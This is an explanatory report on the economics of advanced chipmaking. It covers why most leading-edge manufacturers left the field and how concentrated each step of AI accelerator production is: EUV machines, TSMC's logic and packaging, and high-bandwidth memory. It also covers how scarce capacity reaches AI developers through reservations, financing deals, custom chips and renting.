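GlobalFoundries halted its 7 nanometre programme in August 2018, less than four years after IBM paid it to be a long-term supplier. IBM sued over the halt in 2021, and the companies settled in 2025. The technology seems to have been sound. Jones (2018), in *GLOBALFOUNDRIES Pivot Explained*, thought the process was competitive and wrote that development was going well by all accounts.

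Money was a more obvious problem for GlobalFoundries. Tom Caulfield, its new chief executive, said it needed another $3 billion to reach 12,000 wafers a month, could fund only half from cash flow, and did not expect a good return. Its operating loss had widened from 8 percent of revenue in 2016 to 27 percent in 2017. Its owner, the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, had spent well over $20 billion on it in ten years and now wanted profits, according to AnandTech's *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*.

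CDRinfo's *UMC and GLOBALFOUNDRIES Won't Develop 7nm Technology* puts the price at $2 billion to $4 billion for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, or $40,000 to $100,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity. The figures Jones heard at the company's own conference work out to $250,000 per wafer, which fits the prices of other advanced fabs much better.

Even with the extra $3 billion, the plant would have been small. TSMC calls a fab that starts about 10,000 wafers a month a "mini-fab" and one that starts over 100,000 a "giga-fab", American Affairs reports. The breakdown of one expensive machine disrupts a small plant more, because it has few others to take over the work. Jones estimated that wafers cost several hundred dollars more to make in a fab producing 15,000 a month, the capacity GlobalFoundries was reportedly installing, than in larger fabs. A 7 nanometre wafer sold for perhaps $9,000,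 so the extra cost would hardly have made the plant unviable.

Many customers told Caulfield that they had never planned to use 7 nanometres. Those that did wanted more wafers than GlobalFoundries could make, and others feared that the new process would take resources from the older ones they relied on. The company needed a larger fab to attract large customers, but it had too few committed customers to justify building one.

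In public, GlobalFoundries put more emphasis on the market as a whole. It said that fewer chip designers were moving to the newest nodes and that it would improve its 14 and 12 nanometre processes instead (GlobalFoundries, 2018). In *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the "Bleeding Edge"*, chief technology officer Gary Patton told Samuel Moore that the capacity needed at the leading edge was falling with each node while research costs rose. Patton expected about 75 percent of the market to be at 12 nanometres and above even in 2022.

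GlobalFoundries underestimated the market it was leaving. The forecast it showed at its conference put the 2022 market for 12 nanometres and older at $65 billion and the share of 7 nanometres below a quarter, which implies less than $22 billion for 7 nanometres. TSMC's 2022 results imply that it alone earned around $35 billion from 7 nanometres and smaller. GlobalFoundries may still have been right to leave, because a 12,000-wafer plant could have served little of that market.

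UMC, once a close rival of TSMC, had decided in 2017 to stop competing at the leading edge, and it confirmed that decision after GlobalFoundries' announcement. Patterson (2018) reported in *UMC Slashes Capex* that UMC's new 14 nanometre process brought in only 2 percent of sales at the end of 2017 and that its 28 nanometre products were struggling against competitors. UMC's capital spending fell from $2 billion in 2016 to $1.4 billion in 2017 and about $700 million a year by 2019.

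UMC's co-president Jason Wang told Han and Shen, in *A new chapter for UMC*, that a company with $5 billion in revenue could afford the research, but that capacity required much more investment and so more caution. UMC was spending about 9 percent of its revenue on research, or about $450 million. TSMC was spending a smaller share, 6 to 8 percent, but its sales were nearly seven times as large, so its research spending was between $2 billion and $3 billion.

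The other co-president, SC Chien, traced the decline to the 130 nanometre node. UMC ran into technical trouble, lost market share, and had less revenue to spend on the next process, which Chien called a "vicious circle". After it stopped pursuing the leading edge, UMC could buy capacity cheaply. In 2019 it paid $600 million for a Japanese fab that made over 30,000 wafers a month, or about $20,000 per wafer of monthly output. GlobalFoundries had faced a cost more than twelve times as high for capacity at 7 nanometres.

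### Memory makers and lithography suppliers

A logic foundry that falls behind can still make car chips or display drivers. Makers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, have far fewer such alternatives, because one company's chips can largely replace another's. In a glut, each maker keeps its fabs running as long as the price covers materials and labour, even if it doesn't cover the cost of the fab. This continued production keeps prices low until a maker runs out of cash.

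The German DRAM maker Qimonda ran out of money in January 2009 after prices collapsed, despite a proposed rescue package of €325 million. It was also still replacing a memory cell design that most rivals had already abandoned. Elpida, which combined the DRAM businesses of NEC, Hitachi and Mitsubishi, received ¥30 billion from a Japanese state bank in 2009 but filed for bankruptcy in February 2012, owing about $5.5 billion. It blamed falling prices and the strong yen. Micron bought Elpida the following year, leaving Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as the only large DRAM makers. They are also today's three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory.

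Consolidation among chipmakers also left toolmakers with fewer customers. Design & Reuse's *Samsung, TSMC, and Micron Top List of IC Industry Capacity Leaders* counted only about 15 companies, including memory makers, that would buy the most advanced equipment. Toolmakers had to recover the cost of developing a new kind of lithography machine from that group.

Japan's Nikon and Canon had once led the lithography market, and both worked on EUV. Nikon built a full-size development machine, but neither company brought an EUV machine to volume production. In 2012 three of ASML's customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to buy 23 percent of the company for about €3.9 billion and to contribute another €1.4 billion over five years to its research on EUV and larger wafers. ASML passed the share money on to its other shareholders, so only the €1.4 billion paid for development. The chipmakers' investment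 made EUV more likely to arrive. It probably also made a competitor to ASML less likely, because a second supplier would have had to win orders from three of the largest potential buyers of EUV machines, which now had a stake in ASML's success.

### Why so many firms left

Rising cost is the usual explanation, and Thompson and Spanuth present it most clearly. They estimate that the fixed costs of advanced chipmaking grew 13 percent a year while the semiconductor market grew 5 percent. The remaining firms could keep up with these costs only by taking over the customers of firms that left. As the number of firms fell from 25 to four, the average firm's market share rose by about 14 percent a year, more than enough to make up the difference.

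By their figures, rising fixed costs explain only part of the fall in the number of chipmakers. At those rates, the ratio of fixed costs to market size rose by a factor of about 2.6 between 2002 and 2015. If each firm needed a fixed ratio of sales to fixed costs, the market would have had room for about ten of the original 25. Under the square-root rule from Sutton's theory, it would have had room for about 16. Only four remained. Thompson and Spanuth also calculated that, if the trends continued, the market would support only one maker by some point between 2026 and 2032, but they took this as proof that the trends could not continue. They were right, as three makers remained in late 2026 and revenue from AI chips was climbing.

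Mistakes account for part of the difference. UMC made its mistake at 130 nanometres, and GlobalFoundries abandoned its own 14 nanometre process and licensed Samsung's. Intel made mistakes too. It had planned its 10 nanometre process for the mid-2010s and did not ship it in volume until 2019, by which time TSMC had taken the lead. A bad node can force a small chipmaker out of the leading edge, but Intel was large enough to try again. In 2017 it spent about $25 billion on research, plants and equipment, close to what Mubadala had put into GlobalFoundries in a decade.

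Intel's size has since protected it less. American Affairs estimates that Intel sold 300 to 400 million PC and server processors a year at its peak in 2014 and 190 to 230 million in 2023. One giga-fab could make about 262 million a year. Intel had largely missed out on phones and AI accelerators, so it could no longer fill a single plant of efficient size with its own processors. By 2024, outside suppliers provided about 30 percent of the silicon in its products.

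Subsidies affected which chipmakers survived, but they did not guarantee survival. Abu Dhabi's money kept GlobalFoundries competing at the leading edge for a decade, while Japan's kept Elpida going for less than three years. Hynix nearly collapsed in the early 2000s, but its creditors rescued it in a deal that American and European officials treated as a South Korean state subsidy. Now called SK Hynix, it is one of the three big memory makers. The Taiwanese government was TSMC's largest investor when the company began in 1987.

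Customers' preference for the leader is harder to separate from the other causes, since they preferred TSMC partly because it was large and made few mistakes. TSMC also has no products of its own to favour, whereas a company that brings its design to Intel has to worry that Intel will put its own chips first or learn something that helps it compete. The preference did bring TSMC more revenue per wafer, which rose 13 percent between 2014 and 2019 while falling 2 percent at GlobalFoundries, 14 percent at UMC and 19 percent at SMIC, according to EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*.

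GlobalFoundries is the best test of these explanations because it had a promising process and a rich owner but still could not get enough customers to commit. Most of the 25 chipmakers could not afford to stay at the leading edge. Which ones stayed depended more on who already had high volume, which came partly from luck and partly from avoiding trouble at a critical node.

### Designing chips without a fab

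Foundries made it easier for chipmakers to leave manufacturing and for other companies to start designing chips. In 2017, a designer that had to own a leading-edge fab would have needed about $7 billion to build one. A designer that uses a foundry pays by the wafer instead, and ICLE credits this change with increasing the number of specialised design companies from dozens to thousands. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of creating a specialised chip in 2018 at about $80 million on a leading-edge process, roughly 1 percent of the price of the fab, and $30 million on an older one. The most complex designs cost several times more, which still keeps small companies away from the newest nodes.

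Slower progress in general-purpose processors also helped newcomers. In the early 2000s, when those processors improved by 48 percent a year, a specialised chip twice as fast had to sell about a million units to recover its development cost, because general-purpose processors would soon catch up. Once improvement slowed to 8 percent a year, the number of units needed fell to 81,000. For a chip 100 times as fast, it fell from 83,000 to 15,000. A large internet company could use that many chips in its own data centres, and Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba were among the first to try.

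The number of companies designing advanced chips could grow while the number making them shrank. Each new designer also brought foundries more orders, most of which went to TSMC, and this put the remaining manufacturers under more pressure. After GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nanometre chips, AMD sent all of its first orders for them to TSMC. GlobalFoundries turned its custom-chip design unit into a separate subsidiary so that the unit could buy 7 nanometre manufacturing from other foundries. Marvell, one of the firms that worked on Amazon's Trainium chips, bought the unit in 2019.

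## Which steps of AI chip production are most concentrated

One to three companies dominate each step in making an AI accelerator. ASML has no competitor in EUV machines, TSMC leads by a wide margin in both logic dies and advanced packaging, and three firms share the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The number of suppliers does not reliably predict which step will run short. HBM was the hardest part to get in late 2025, even though its suppliers are the most evenly matched of any manufacturing step.

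### One index for every step

Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of squared market shares and equals 10,000 for a monopoly. Market research often names a few large firms and groups the rest together. Akimitsu adds up the squared shares of only the named firms. This treats the rest as many tiny firms, so the result is a lower bound. In packaging, TSMC's 90 percent share gives an index of 8,100. If a single rival had the other 10 percent, the index would be 8,200, so the assumption makes little difference there.

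Akimitsu gives no index for logic or accelerator design, so the figures for those two steps come from applying the same rule to the leading firm's share alone.

| Step | Main suppliers | Leading share | Index | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 | Only maker |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with Intel, ASE and Amkor far behind | 90% | 8,100 | One TrendForce estimate |
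| Leading-edge logic | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | about 90% | about 8,100 | Assumption used by Epoch AI |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | 86% | about 7,400 | Analyst estimates |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57% | 4,174 | Counterpoint Research estimates |

Only the EUV score doesn't depend on sales estimates. The packaging score is the square of one market tracker's share estimate, and squaring magnifies any error. If the true share were 80 percent, the score would be about 6,400. The HBM score also comes from a single tracker, and shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent reproduce it exactly. Akimitsu reserves the label "measured" for primary counts and official statistics, which no step in the table has. One example of such data is the US Geological Survey's figures for gallium, a metal used in some chips. China produces 99 percent of it, which gives an index of 9,804.

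Akimitsu defends these narrow market definitions by arguing that buyers have no substitute for any of the steps. This is convincing for EUV but less so for packaging, because CoWoS is TSMC's own process and other companies have processes that do the same job.

### EUV machines and leading-edge logic

A competitor to ASML would have to build an EUV machine, which is very different from older lithography tools. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. It also needs a light source bright and reliable enough to run in a fab day and night. The competitor would then need a leading chipmaker willing to spend years testing its machines. A fab can do without EUV by printing fine layers in several passes on older equipment, as China's SMIC does, but the extra passes raise costs and make defects more likely.

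Analysts usually put TSMC's share of advanced logic capacity at around 90 percent. That figure may include 7 nanometre chips, so Epoch AI uses a range of 85 to 95 percent for 5 nanometres and below, which corresponds to a concentration index of roughly 7,200 to 9,000. Akimitsu's figure of 92 percent is Taiwan's share of leading-edge production, not TSMC's.

Samsung and Intel need good yields on large dies and committed customers to become real alternatives to TSMC for AI chips. The shortage at TSMC is bringing them some customers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Samsung has won work on two Tesla chips that TSMC will also make, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Packaging makes it harder for customers to leave TSMC. *The GPU Tsunami*, from Creative Strategies, points out that TSMC sells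 the wafer and the packaging slot as one platform. A company that takes its dies elsewhere must also find someone to package them.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM production is the one manufacturing step where market shares have changed a lot. SK Hynix's share of revenue fell from 64 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 50 percent a year later, while Samsung's rose from 15 to 33 percent, according to Counterpoint figures in 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. Micron had 18 percent in the second quarter of 2026. (The latest shares add up to 101 percent, as EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) notes, presumably because of rounding.) These shares give a concentration index of about 3,900, down from nearly 4,800 a year earlier if Micron held the rest of the market then.

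Samsung may since have taken the lead. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* that the investment bank Bernstein estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred these figures from regional export statistics, so they are rough. UBS forecasts that Samsung will ship 41 percent of HBM bits in 2027 and SK Hynix 39 percent. A market split equally among three suppliers would still score 3,333 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, far above the US threshold for high concentration, so the index can fall much further only if a fourth supplier enters.

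Samsung caught up by using a newer DRAM process than its rivals and by making the base die, the bottom layer that connects the stack to the processor, in its own 4 nanometre foundry. Its HBM4, the newest generation, transfers data about 22 percent faster than the fastest HBM3E. SK Hynix, despite its long lead, had trouble with HBM4's data signals. TrendForce reported in June that the problem had delayed customers' approval and pushed full-scale production into the third quarter.

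A fourth supplier would need an advanced DRAM process, good yields on tall stacks, and approval from a large accelerator designer. China's ChangXin Memory has at least some of the scale needed, with 9 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Counterpoint expects its share to come under pressure as rivals ship more expensive HBM4, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

### Advanced packaging

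Packaging looks like the easiest manufacturing step for a second supplier to take on, since several companies already do it. TSMC has outsourced some CoWoS work to firms such as ASE and Amkor, and Nvidia used Amkor for H200 chips bound for China. Intel sells a process called EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer. According to Chiam and colleagues, Google and Amazon are adopting EMIB to different degrees for their TPU and Trainium chips.

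A new packager's main difficulty is that the parts it handles are expensive. When packaging fails, the logic dies and memory inside usually become scrap too. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US accelerator designers spent $8.3 billion on CoWoS packaging in 2025 and $38.5 billion on the logic and memory that went into it, or about $4.60 of parts for each dollar of packaging. TSMC's CoWoS yields exceed 98 percent, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). A rival with a 90 percent yield would have to charge about 46 percent less than TSMC for packaging to make a working accelerator cost the same.

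Package size is another obstacle for a second packager. TSMC's C.C. Wei said in October that the company was mass-producing packages with five times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and that he believed no other company could. 张 reports that versions with nine and fourteen times the single-exposure area are in development. A second packager therefore has to match packages that keep getting larger, although it can start with smaller or older accelerators.

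### Accelerator design

Chip design is less concentrated than packaging, and the difference is larger than Nvidia's 86 percent share of accelerator sales suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips used about 59 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, compared with 13 percent for Google's and 9 percent for AMD's. One likely reason Nvidia's share of sales is higher than its share of production is that it sells its chips at high margins, while Google and Amazon design theirs mainly for their own data centres, so those chips may never be counted as sales.

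The index for accelerator design is about 3,700 if market share is measured by CoWoS consumption. It is about 4,900 if share is measured by HBM consumption, because Nvidia took 69 percent of HBM by value. Both figures are well below the sales-based figure of 7,400, and they better describe the supply of computing hardware.

Design also has the most plausible newcomers. Meta, Microsoft and Tesla all design AI chips, though Epoch AI doesn't track them. A new designer needs engineers, money, software that developers will use, and a place in TSMC's production schedule. Existing rivals can also gain share. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging to rise and Nvidia's to fall in 2027.

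### How much of each component AI chips used

To find out which steps were scarce, one has to compare demand with capacity. Epoch AI did this for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It estimated how many accelerators each company produced, starting from sales and adjusting for inventories, chips stranded by export controls, and the weeks between making a component and selling the finished product. It then converted the number of chips into components. For packaging, the calculation is

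$$\text{CoWoS wafers} = \frac{\text{accelerators}}{\text{packages per wafer} \times \text{yield}}.$$

If 16 packages fit on a wafer and 95 percent of them work, a million accelerators take about 66,000 wafers. Dividing that number by the total wafer supply gives the share of supply those accelerators use. The estimate for Nvidia in 2025 was 377,000 wafers, close to outside analysts' figures.

Supply was also hard to estimate. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI interpolated between analysts' year-end estimates. It worked out the number of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue and assumptions about prices, and the size of the HBM market from memory makers' statements and Counterpoint's market-share figures. To account for the uncertainty, it repeated the calculation thousands of times with different plausible values.

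Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers. In its later, more detailed data set, the shares are 87 percent for CoWoS, 90 percent for HBM and 10 percent for logic. The two versions treat production delays and inventories differently, but the gap between logic and the other two components is far too large for that to explain.

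### Concentration and scarcity

TSMC dominates logic about as thoroughly as packaging, yet AI companies had much more room to expand in logic. Phones and PCs used most of the advanced wafers, and Apple alone probably took more 3 nanometre wafers than all four accelerator designers combined. An AI company could get more by outbidding a phone maker. In packaging and HBM, AI chips already used nearly all the supply, so one accelerator designer could get more mainly by taking supply from another.

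Measured by revenue shares, DRAM as a whole is much less concentrated than HBM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38 percent of total DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 29, Micron 21 and ChangXin 9, for a concentration index of about 2,800. Even so, the shortage raised prices so much that DRAM revenue was almost five times as high as a year earlier, while the number of bits shipped grew only about 4 percent, 凤凰网 reports. HBM revenue roughly doubled over the same period.

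Concentration still matters in a shortage because buyers cannot switch to another supplier, and one supplier's mistake affects all of them. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Chiam and colleagues argue that this left the company unprepared for the demand for 3 nanometre chips. If there had been several large foundries, one of them might have expanded sooner. But having several suppliers does not guarantee enough supply, as all three HBM makers also ran short.

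Akimitsu points out that a rise in a component's price raises the cost of the product roughly in proportion to the component's share of that cost. CoWoS made up about 16 percent of the four designers' component spending in 2025, so the 20 percent rise described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* would add only about 3 percent to the cost of an accelerator's components, and less to its selling price. A designer would gladly pay that to get its chips packaged. HBM was 60 percent of component spending that year, so a 20 percent increase in its price would add 12 percent.

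### From packaging to memory to 3 nanometre wafers

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates date the first change of bottleneck quite precisely.

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS used by the four designers | Share of HBM used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging constraints eased because TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity during 2025. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) tightened, since the new chips used much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the H100. Nvidia also appears to have bought memory before it needed it.

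The change in the HBM column is partly due to US export controls. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the restrictions took effect at the end of 2024, and Samsung alone may have shipped them 7 million stacks that December. Once Chinese companies were cut off, the four American designers' share would have risen even if demand hadn't grown. Epoch AI warns that its quarterly figures are less reliable than its annual ones, and that the fourth-quarter HBM estimate is sensitive to assumptions about inventories. But SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, which suggests that HBM was scarce.

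In 2026 the leading accelerators moved to 3 nanometres at about the same time. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3 nanometre processes, and AMD's accelerators partly use them. In March, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12 percent, which counts only the dies in four companies' accelerators as a share of all 3 to 5 nanometre wafers. The SemiAnalysis estimate covers one node and includes the processors and networking chips that work alongside accelerators.

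Even allowing for that, the change in logic chips is large. AI companies could easily outbid phone makers when AI used a small part of the supply, but now that AI's share is 86 percent, little is left to take. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the phone industry's 3 nanometre wafers to AI in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. If each needs eight stacks of HBM, as Blackwell does, those GPUs would also require 5.6 million more stacks.

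Later reports confirm the shortage of wafers but do not update the 86 percent figure. In the third quarter, 3 nanometre chips brought in 33 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, more than any other node. Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that it was impossible to tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC has planned another 3 nanometre fab since the March estimate, but it will open too late to change the 2027 figure.

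Packaging supply has not eased as much as analysts expected in the spring. Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as tight but easing, and TrendForce expected the shortfall to shrink from about 20 percent early in 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. In July, however, Wei still called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 2 and 3 nanometre wafers and packaging were all in short supply in September.

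Analysts also disagree about which step is most constrained now. SemiAnalysis puts 3 nanometre wafers at or near the top, while TechSoda argues that the main constraint has moved from packaging to HBM. The constraint may differ by company, since one chip designer may have plenty of wafers but too little HBM while its competitor has the opposite problem. Across the industry, wafer and memory supply both seem close to their limits, with packaging not far behind.

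### How fast each step can grow

TSMC can expand packaging fastest. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment for a CoWoS line takes at least seven to nine months to arrive after it is ordered. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) reports that monthly capacity was about 70,000 wafers in 2025 and was on course to pass 130,000 by the end of 2026, well above the 110,000 originally planned. The target for 2027 is at least 200,000. Some in the industry expect up to 260,000 by the end of that year, though AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 2028 for that figure.

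Logic capacity takes longer to expand because TSMC has run out of cleanroom space and must finish new buildings before it can install more tools. It has tried to get more output from existing fabs by moving some production steps to other plants. Chiam and colleagues expected its 3 nanometre lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. The next large additions are a second Arizona fab, due to start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an extra 3 nanometre fab in Tainan in the first half of 2028, according to 张.

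Memory makers face a similar wait, with most of their major new fabs due in 2028. They could make more HBM sooner by using wafers now devoted to ordinary DRAM, but a gigabit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabit of ordinary memory, and nearly four times as much for HBM4. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25 percent fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand, but that the same wafers would produce only enough HBM to meet about 20 to 27 percent of it. High DRAM prices have also made ordinary memory about as profitable as HBM or more so, which removes the usual reason to switch. SK Hynix moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM when its HBM4 was late.

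If the steps of production start in balance and the chip design stays the same, accelerator output can grow only as fast as the slowest step. If packaging capacity grows by 50 percent in a year, wafer supply by 30 percent and memory supply by 20 percent, output can grow by only 20 percent. Slow growth in one step can also hold back investment in the others. TSMC has little reason to build packaging lines that would sit idle for lack of wafers, and Chiam and colleagues say it plans CoWoS capacity with the limits on 3 nanometre production in mind.

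Stockpiles can postpone the limit for a few months. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, from raw materials to finished chips. New designs can also change the limit. Nvidia's B300 has 50 percent more memory than the B200, so if the supply of HBM doubled, it would be enough for only a third more B300s than the number of B200s the original supply allowed. Each B300 may do more work, so the number of accelerators could understate the growth in compute.

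Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues that ASML's output of EUV machines, fewer than 100 a year, could become the final limit on AI chips after 2028, Wallstreetcn (2026) reports. According to notes on an interview with Patel in 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, ASML makes about 70 machines a year and might reach 100 by 2030, for a total of around 700 machines. Each gigawatt of AI chips requires 3.5 machines, so 700 could support at most 200 gigawatts, and only if they made nothing else. ASML has since announced plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by about 30 percent in 2027, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*. Starting from 70 machines, that would mean about 91 a year in 2027, compared with the 100 that Patel thought possible by 2030.

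## How scarce chip capacity reaches AI developers

Chip suppliers sell much of their output before they make it, mostly to companies that can promise to pay for years to come. An AI developer therefore needs good credit as well as money to order accelerators or sign a 20-year lease on a data centre. Otherwise, it has to rent from a company that reserved the chips earlier, and short rentals are expensive.

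### From the fab to the data centre

Allocation starts with a forecast, because TSMC needs years to add capacity. Wei says the company plans jointly with its customers and their customers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC boosts US investment by US$100B*). For GPUs, these are Nvidia and the cloud companies that buy from it.

Memory makers also commit their output early. Micron told investors in December 2025 that it had agreed on the price and volume of all the HBM it would make in 2026. A chip designer that first approached Micron a month later could have got 2026 HBM only if an earlier customer gave some up.

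Chip designers secure their supply with capacity reservations, contracts that entitle a buyer to future output and often require partial prepayment. The buyer takes the risk that its own sales will fall short. In early 2025 the United States began requiring export licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase obligations it no longer needed, according to *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, an unsigned summary of one of the company's filings. The summary also puts Nvidia's prepaid supply agreements at $3.5 billion, equal to about 7 percent of its total supply commitments at the time. If that is right, Nvidia secured most of its supply by promising to pay later, which suppliers accept only from a buyer they trust.

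Hyperscalers then order the finished accelerators, also well in advance. Amazon's cloud business agreed in August 2026 to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. It also sells to "neoclouds", younger cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialise in renting out accelerators. Most developers get access to accelerators at this stage, either by renting them from a hyperscaler or neocloud or as partners who help to finance a new site.

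Good credit helps at this step too. Customers normally pay Nvidia shortly after delivery, but it gives some investment-grade buyers with large projects between 90 days and a year to pay (Nvidia 2026). Other customers pay in advance. Nvidia received $15.6 billion this way in the six months to July 2026, equal to about 9 percent of its revenue. It doesn't identify these customers, but companies with weak credit ratings are obvious candidates.

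### How much Nvidia has reserved

Nvidia's supply commitments have grown much faster than its sales. The October 2025 figure below is from a copy of the company's financial commentary at Boardroom Alpha, and the latest figure is from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Revenue in the quarter | Commitments in quarters of revenue |
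|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $81.6 billion | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

The commitments are mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities. Of the $279 billion in July, $267 billion was due by January 2029. Nvidia's production costs in the October quarter were about $29 billion, so $390 billion would pay for more than three years of output at that rate, or for much less time if the company keeps growing.

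The total overstates what Nvidia must buy, because Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some agreements before placing firm orders. Even so, few companies could sign contracts on this scale. A rival chip designer with a tenth of Nvidia's revenue would have to persuade the same three memory makers that it will also still be buying in 2029.

### Buying from Nvidia

Companies usually measure large AI data centres by their electrical power. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems costs about $60 billion including the site, and Nvidia receives about $40 billion of that. Nvidia expects a 4.25 gigawatt campus to hold about 1.5 million GPUs. By those figures, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, roughly the number OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, would use 0.28 gigawatts and cost about $17 billion.

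Even the leading developers can't finance many such clusters alone. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts in August that frontier labs were growing faster than "their balance sheets and credit profiles can support". Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in these labs. It is also working with six large investment firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, that plan to raise over $500 billion from outside investors for the labs' infrastructure.

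In the largest single deal, an OpenAI affiliate will lease 4.25 gigawatts from SB Energy at a site in Ohio. Nvidia has guaranteed part of the lease and power payments, up to $105 billion, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will house only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. The deal gives OpenAI a data centre that it could not have leased on its own credit, but makes it hard for OpenAI to use another company's chips there for up to 20 years. The first phase should open in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028, so the guarantee will not ease OpenAI's shortage before then.

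Kress expected labs that depend on Nvidia's financial support to provide roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year. This creates a risk for both sides, since Nvidia's finances now depend partly on whether those labs succeed. Nvidia says it could move the hardware to other customers if a lab failed. That is plausible while demand exceeds supply, but less so in a slump, when several labs might fail together.

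### Designing a chip

A developer with its own chip can avoid paying Nvidia's large profit margin. Nvidia kept 74.8 percent of its revenue in the October quarter as gross profit, so it spent about 25 cents on production for each dollar of sales.

The savings could cover the cost of a design quickly. At $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia receives about $113,000 for each GPU with its share of processors and networking, and spends about $28,000 to make them. If a developer's own equivalent cost twice as much to make, $57,000, the developer would save about $57,000 per unit and recover a $725 million design, the earlier estimate for a 2 nanometre chip, after some 13,000 units. This calculation leaves out software and a design partner's fees, and assumes that the chip performs as well as Nvidia's, which would be hard to achieve on a first attempt.

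OpenAI has designed a chip called Jalapeño, and an analyst on the August call said OpenAI was claiming it was better than Nvidia's Blackwell. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, replied that many custom chips only run models, and only for one cloud or service, whereas customers can use Nvidia's chips for every stage of AI work in any cloud. Lenders know that a developer can more easily resell or rent out hardware that everyone uses. A newcomer with its own chip would avoid Nvidia's prices but would still have to queue with Nvidia for supply from TSMC and the memory makers, which is the larger obstacle.

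### Renting

Anthropic has become one of the leading developers mainly by renting computing capacity. It trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. In October 2025 it announced a deal with Google for up to a million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars and expected to provide over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. A month later Nvidia announced that Anthropic would also take a first gigawatt of Nvidia systems.

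Adapting software written for one kind of chip to run well on another takes a good deal of engineering time, but developers that use several kinds find that a delay at one supplier disrupts them less. Anthropic can also draw on capacity that Google and Amazon reserved through their own chip programmes, so it doesn't rely entirely on Nvidia's allocation.

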